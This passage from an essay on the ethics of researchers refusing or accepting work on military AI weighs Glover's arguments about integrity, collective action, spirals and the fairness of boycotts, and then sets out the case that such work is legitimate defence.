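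Glover isn't persuaded by the reply from integrity, because he thinks people can dismiss some of their moral feelings without losing their identity. Someone who recoils from animal experiments, for example, might dismiss that feeling after considering what medicine has learned from such experiments. He also doubts that a harmful act is worse than a failure to act whose harm is just as foreseeable. The reply seems strongest when the harm to others is small or speculative, as it is for George. It is weak when the researcher knows that particular people will probably die because she stayed away.

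Those who see this as a collective action problem reply that the objection treats everyone else's choice as fixed, when the colleague may be accepting only because he expects her to accept if he doesn't. Glover doesn't think it helps to ask instead what would happen if everyone refused. Someone who asks this while ignoring what others will really do can reach disastrous conclusions, such as that a country should disarm alone, and someone who takes their behaviour into account is back to weighing the consequences of one person's choice.

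He has more faith in what he calls spirals, in which each refusal makes the next one more likely. But nobody can tell beforehand where a spiral will start. The SDI pledge grew from campaigns on two campuses to thousands of signatures, whereas Alex Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind seems to have started nothing similar.

Once a boycott exists, fairness becomes a reason to join it. Glover accepts that someone who stops pushing a car up a hill treats the others unfairly, because they have to push harder. A researcher who breaks a boycott is similarly unfair to colleagues who have given up money to put pressure on the sponsor. She makes their sacrifice less likely to work, while facing less competition for the grants.

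### If the work is legitimate

These arguments are much less persuasive to people who don't think military AI is wrong. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, the first term is zero if the badness is zero, and without a wrongdoer there is no wrongful purpose to share. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia disclose that they regard killing any human being as a profound and unrepairable harm. Many researchers would answer that killing an invading soldier can be justified.

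Defenders of this work argue that a government has a duty to protect its citizens and needs weapons to do it. It owes its soldiers equipment that works, and it owes civilians near a target weapons that can distinguish them from fighters. In a democracy, voters choose the people who decide how to use those weapons. On this view, a researcher who makes the weapons more reliable is doing something good. She can lend her name to it as gladly as a doctor lends hers to a vaccination campaign, and she doesn't need to argue that someone else would have done the work anyway.

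She might even turn the argument from fairness against those who refuse, saying that they are like the person who has stopped pushing the car, because they enjoy an army's protection while others do the work and take the blame.

A researcher who refuses can reply that accepting an army's protection doesn't commit anyone to helping with every weapon it wants. Many people who support national defence would agree and would judge each programme separately. They might work on missile defence but not on software that picks out people to kill.

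Even someone with no objection to a weapon has to be honest about it, which is why Roy Woodruff gave up his post at Livermore.
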